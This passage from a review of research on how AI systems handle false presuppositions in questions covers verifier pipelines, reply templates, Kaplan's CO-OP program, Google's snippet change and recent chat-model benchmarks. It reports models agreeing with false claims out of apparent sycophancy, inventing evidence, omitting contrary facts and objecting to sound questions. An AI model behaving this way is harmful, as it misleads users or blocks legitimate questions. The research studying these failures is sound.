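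The test's design may explain part of the low score on Cancer-Myth. As in the 2021 study, the checker was given each assumption without its question, and medical assumptions often depend on a particular patient. In one question, an oncologist has strongly recommended that a pregnant woman with breast cancer end her pregnancy. The annotators wrote the assumption as a general claim that terminating the pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment. A checker could reasonably reject that claim, even though the question is sound. Syn-QA2's assumptions are mostly self-contained and about named people and things, which may be one reason Gemini 3 Flash did much better there.

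### How far the findings apply

Wang and colleagues did not test any OpenAI or Anthropic models or a larger version of Gemini, so their results do not show how the strongest models behave. Gemini 3 Flash also judged the responses, including its own. Its scores compared well with those of three graduate students on the other benchmarks, but the researchers left Cancer-Myth out of this comparison because judging it required medical expertise. The 13% weighting may also be too low for questions about cancer.

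Other studies have found a similar trade-off. The 2026 version of *Cancer-Myth* reports that none of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet corrected more than 43% of the false assumptions. Strategies such as prompt tuning could raise accuracy to 80%, but they also caused false alarms on 41% of the ordinary questions.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested a simpler instruction, to point out any false assumption, on 240 CREPE questions, half of which contained one. Without any special instruction, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of the false assumptions. With the instruction, it challenged 74% of the flawed questions but also 57% of the sound ones. For instance, it wrongly objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5 7B challenged 76% of the flawed questions and 78% of the sound ones, so it did not distinguish between them.

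Wagner then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict which questions were flawed. He gave Llama the instruction only when the probe predicted a problem. Llama then challenged 42% of flawed questions and 14% of sound ones. When the instruction was instead added to the same number of randomly chosen questions, the rates were 26% and 20%. The probe made Llama more selective, but Llama still missed more than half of the false assumptions.

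Some changes improve performance on one kind of question without harming the other. In the tests by Sathyanathan and colleagues, reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 70% to 83% on queries that presupposed true claims and from 72% to 73% on those that presupposed false ones. But for Qwen 3 8B, reasoning raised accuracy on false claims from 55% to 67% and lowered it on true claims from 77% to 70%. Wang and colleagues also found an exception in their own data. When Gemini 3 Flash answered Syn-QA2 questions directly, web search raised the share of false assumptions it fully corrected from 76% to 89%, and the model still answered about 90% of ordinary questions without challenging them.

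## Telling the user, and the effect on the whole system

When a verifier finds an assumption that the evidence does not support, the system has to tell the user. Kim and colleagues did this with a fixed phrase. People preferred these replies to "unanswerable" alone, but adding the assumptions to an existing question-answering model barely changed its accuracy.

### The reply template

The system puts one of two openings in front of the unsupported presupposition, depending on the presupposition's type. One is "This question is unanswerable because we could not verify that" and the other ends "because it is unclear that".

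For example, one NQ query asks when the fourth *Back to the Future* film comes out. The template produces the clumsy reply that the system could not verify that "there is some point in time that" the film comes out. It would be more fluent to write that the system could not verify that the film will ever come out. Kim and colleagues rewrote such replies by hand for their user study and left automating this to future work.

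The template uses "could not verify" rather than "false" because an assumption that one Wikipedia page doesn't support may still be true. This wording is correct either way, but less informative. A user who asks which linguist invented the lightbulb would learn that the system found no such linguist, but not that Edison was an inventor with no background in linguistics.

People usually correct each other more directly. Yu and colleagues studied the Reddit replies to 50 questions with false presuppositions and found that 68% contained an explicit cue that the presupposition was false, most often a negation. Four-fifths of these cues came in the first sentence, and the rest of the reply usually explained the mistake. When someone asked how power plants store current, the reply began "It's not being stored at all" and went on to describe how the grid balances supply and demand. The 2021 template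 flags the problem more tentatively and doesn't include this kind of explanation.

### Kaplan's precedent

The idea of answering a flawed question by denying its presupposition goes back to at least 1978, when Kaplan called such an answer a "corrective indirect response" in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*. Yu and colleagues credit him with the idea, but Kim and colleagues do not cite him.

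Kaplan, then at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that even a correct answer can mislead. Suppose a customer asks which of a shop's departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners, and no department sells knives. "None" is correct, but it implies that some departments sell knives. "No departments sell knives" corrects that mistake and also answers the question.

The existence of knife departments is not strictly a presupposition here, because "none" is a correct answer. Kaplan used the broader term "presumption" for anything implied by all of a question's direct answers, or by all but one. If a presumption is false, at most one answer can be correct, so an asker who knew it was false would have no reason to ask. The term also covers question words, whose status as presuppositions is doubtful, because every answer to "Who did Jane talk to?" except "nobody" implies that she talked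 to someone.

Kaplan built these corrections into CO-OP, a program that answered English questions from a database. It handled "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" as follows:

1. It turned the question into a graph of four linked sets: students, Fs, Linguistics and courses.
2. It searched the database for entries that matched the whole graph and, if it found any, listed them.
3. If it found none, it searched for each connected part of the graph separately, such as "Linguistics courses".
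4. It reported the smallest part that had no matches, for example "I don't know of any linguistics courses."

Like the 2021 template, this wording describes what information the system has rather than what is true. CO-OP also handled questions that wrongly presuppose there is only one of something, a case Kim and colleagues left for later. They suggested that a system could give all the possible answers instead of objecting. In Kaplan's sample session, a user asks for the contact at NASA Headquarters, and CO-OP lists several without comment.

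CO-OP checked assumptions only after a search found nothing, so it never rejected a question it could answer. Recent verifiers often reject answerable questions, because they check assumptions before answering and reject many true ones. However, Kaplan's approach is hard to apply to ordinary text. A database search can return nothing, but a search of the web or Wikipedia nearly always finds something that looks like an answer, such as "Thomas Edison".

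### The user preference study

Kim and colleagues tested their replies on 100 questions that two of the authors had independently judged, with high confidence, to be unanswerable because of a failed presupposition. The questions were therefore clear examples of the problem, not a random sample.

Five raters from Google's internal crowdsourcing platform compared four types of reply. The table shows the replies to a question about where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel.

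| Type of reply | Reply, in paraphrase | Why the researchers included it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The question is unanswerable | It is the best that a standard single-document system can do |
| Presupposition-based | It is unanswerable because the system could not verify that anyone can buy one anywhere | It is the best that the proposed system could do |
| Extractive | It is unanswerable because the squirrel grows to 20 cm and glides between trees | It tests whether people just prefer longer replies on the right topic |
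| Open-domain | The owner of "the prodigal gnome" decided to keep it and not sell it on eBay again | It tests whether searching all of Wikipedia solves the problem |

The open-domain replies came from Dense Passage Retrieval, a 2020 system that searches Wikipedia. Kim and colleagues turned its output into complete sentences so that raters would not mark it down for poor grammar.

Raters compared four types of reply in pairs. Each rater saw all six pairs for every question, which made 3,000 judgements. Raters imagined that they had typed the question into two systems, then chose the reply they preferred, or marked both as good or both as bad. The order of the comparisons and the side on which each reply appeared were random.

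Raters preferred the presupposition-based replies to all three alternatives, and the preference over the simple reply was especially clear. This supports telling users which assumption failed.

However, two of the three alternatives were weak. The extractive reply gave a random sentence as a reason, which made it longer but absurd, and the open-domain reply was often irrelevant. A harder test would have included a flat denial, or a correction followed by something useful. CO-OP sometimes gave the second kind of reply. When it found nothing that NASA Headquarters sponsored in numerical methods, it reported this and listed what NASA Headquarters sponsored in other areas.

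The presupposition-based replies were also all correct and polished by hand. The study therefore doesn't measure how people react to a wrong correction, such as being told that the system could not verify something they know to be true. Kim and colleagues also note that they measured only preference, not other qualities such as trustworthiness.

### Adding presuppositions to a question-answering model

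Kim and colleagues tested whether the first two steps could help an ordinary extractive model, but they did not run all three steps together as a system that replies to users. They used Extended Transformer Construction (ETC), a 2020 Google model for long documents. ETC picks out a long answer (usually a paragraph) and a short answer from a page, or marks the question unanswerable.

They added the presuppositions to ETC's input in two ways:

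- **Flat:** They attached the presuppositions and their verification labels (0 or 1) to the end of the question.
- **Structured:** They used ETC's "global tokens", extra units of input that each represent a stretch of text, such as a sentence. Each presupposition got its own global token, which carried its verification label. The words of a presupposition could interact only with one another and with that token, so they stayed separate from the question.

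The labels came from the NLI model trained on QNLI, without further training, and not from the best verifier.

| Input to ETC | Average F1 | Accuracy on whether a question is answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.645 | 0.695 |
| With presuppositions (flat) | 0.641 | 0.702 |
| With labels (flat) | 0.645 | 0.687 |
| With presuppositions and labels (flat) | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| With presuppositions and labels (structured) | 0.649 | 0.703 |

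The structured version raised average F1, the mean of the scores for long and short answers, by only 0.4 points. Kim and colleagues note that another recent advance on NQ had gained about 2 points. They tried four training settings for each version and kept the one with the best average F1, so a difference this small could easily come from the choice of settings.

Accuracy in judging whether a question is answerable rose by 0.8 points, a difference significant only at the 89% confidence level. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 11% of the time, and researchers usually require 5% or less.

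The table also gives little evidence that checking the presuppositions helped. Presuppositions alone brought accuracy to 0.702, and adding labels to the flat version did not change it. Labels alone lowered accuracy to 0.687. Kim and colleagues blame the poor quality of the labels, which is plausible given the verifier's score. They also suggest that presuppositions could help ETC identify which words on the page matter, which would not require checking the presuppositions.

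### Changes in individual answers

The overall gain was small, but the structured version changed many predictions in both directions. It correctly switched to "unanswerable" on 11.9% of unanswerable questions and to "answerable" on 6.7% of answerable ones. Kim and colleagues see this difference as a sign that ETC was using unverified presuppositions to recognise unanswerable questions.

But there were also wrong switches, 9.1% to "unanswerable" and 9.2% to "answerable". If these are shares of the answerable and unanswerable questions respectively, the structured version improved by 2.7 points on unanswerable questions and got worse by 2.4 points on answerable ones. That would mean it had mainly become more likely to call any question unanswerable. This reading is uncertain, because it implies a smaller overall gain than the 0.8 points reported. Kim and colleagues also don't report how many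 answers change when the original model is retrained, so some of the switches may be unrelated to presuppositions.

One success involved the query "who played david brent's girlfriend in the office", about the British sitcom. The supplied page was about the Christmas specials, in which Brent arranges to meet a woman voiced by Julia Davis. The original model answered "Julia Davis", although the page does not describe the woman as his girlfriend. The structured version changed the answer to "unanswerable", possibly because the verifier found no support for the presupposition that Brent has a girlfriend.

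When asked about Loihi, the underwater volcano, the original model correctly answered that it originates from the Hawaii hotspot. The structured version changed this correct answer to "unanswerable", probably because the verifier misjudged the presupposition containing "it".

Even when the structured version succeeded, it gave the kind of reply that raters had liked much less. Someone who asked about Brent's girlfriend would see only "unanswerable", without learning that the page mentions no girlfriend.

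### Google's change to search results

In August 2022, Google announced a different approach to false premises in its search engine. It had trained its systems to detect them and withhold the "featured snippet", a box at the top of the results that highlights an answer from a web page. Google gave the example of "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", which its search engine had answered with the correct date of Lincoln's assassination. Google said the update cut snippets for such queries by 40%. It did not mention the 2021 paper or say how often the new system withheld a snippet for a question with no false premise.

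Withholding a snippet leaves the false assumption uncorrected, since the user isn't told that Snoopy killed nobody. But it also does less harm when the system wrongly flags a question whose assumptions are true. The user still gets the ordinary search results, whereas a wrong correction could make them doubt something true.

In the same announcement, Google extended its warnings about poor search results to queries where it had little confidence in the results overall. One warning reads "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search". Like the 2021 template, it describes the available evidence without stating that the user is wrong, but it does not identify a particular assumption.

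AI-written summaries have since joined snippets at the top of search results, and they can also repeat false claims. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested chatbots and these summaries on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the summaries did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The queries drew on false stories in general, so the results do not measure how well these systems handle presuppositions.

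### Chat models without a separate pipeline

Chat models can correct a false assumption in their own words, without a separate generator, verifier or template. To see how often they do, Sathyanathan and colleagues collected about 13,000 claims and turned each into five queries with increasingly strong presuppositions:

1. A neutral question
2. A question that suggests a tentative belief in the claim
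3. A question that treats the claim as true, usually by referring to evidence for it
4. A request for an article or report that supports the claim
5. A demand for such an article, with citations

A language model classified each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. The table shows how often the models' responses agreed with true claims and disagreed with false ones, averaged over the five kinds of query.

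| Model | False claims, without reasoning | False claims, with reasoning | True claims, without reasoning | True claims, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% | 58% | 64% | 75% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 55% | 67% | 77% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60% | 66% | 80% | 77% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63% | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 73% | 70% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 74% | 87% | 86% |

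For GPT-5 Mini, "without reasoning" means its minimal reasoning setting. These averages, including the 26–42% of false claims that reasoning models left unchallenged, also cover neutral questions, which presuppose nothing. They count a neutral response to a false claim as a failure, so they don't show how often models actively endorsed a false presupposition.

Strong wording made the models less accurate. When prompts demanded articles supporting false claims, reasoning models failed to challenge 37–70% of the claims. A model that complies may be following the instruction rather than accepting the claim, but the user still gets an article that supports something false.

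Reasoning also led the models to give fewer neutral responses and use a more confident tone, even when they were wrong. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. In 43%, it had misrepresented facts, selected only supporting evidence or left out evidence against the claim. About 12% contained invented evidence, nearly always in response to requests or demands for an article. The 2021 template would at least have told users that the system could not verify the claim, which these models often failed to do even when they had expressed uncertainty in their reasoning.

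Users also cannot rely on an answer's style to tell whether their question has a false presupposition. Wagner tested models on 1,000 CREPE questions, half of them with false presuppositions, and found that the models answered flawed questions as fluently as sound ones.

Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that models may treat agreement as what the user wants, a tendency known as sycophancy. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, instead explain the failure to challenge harmful beliefs through pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Accommodation means accepting what others take for granted, and ordinary conversation would be slow without it. Epistemic vigilance is the opposite, checking whether a claim or its source deserves trust.

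### Results for newer models

Sathyanathan and colleagues tested models from December 2025 or earlier. Some results exist for 2026 models, but they come from different tests and are not directly comparable.

Anthropic included a false-premise test in its April 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80% of false premises, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 76%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 57%. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these scores can't be compared with those in earlier cards. The scores also cover only false premises, so they don't show how often the models wrongly challenged true ones.

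Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists no separate false-premise test in its contents. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions from memory less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

Small models vary widely in how often they invent answers to questions with false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) used 110 such questions, including some about things that don't exist, to test a model that runs on the user's own device. The model invented an answer to 69% of them, while comparable models from the Gemma, Llama and Ministral families did so for about 26%, 13% and 7%. The on-device model wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions.
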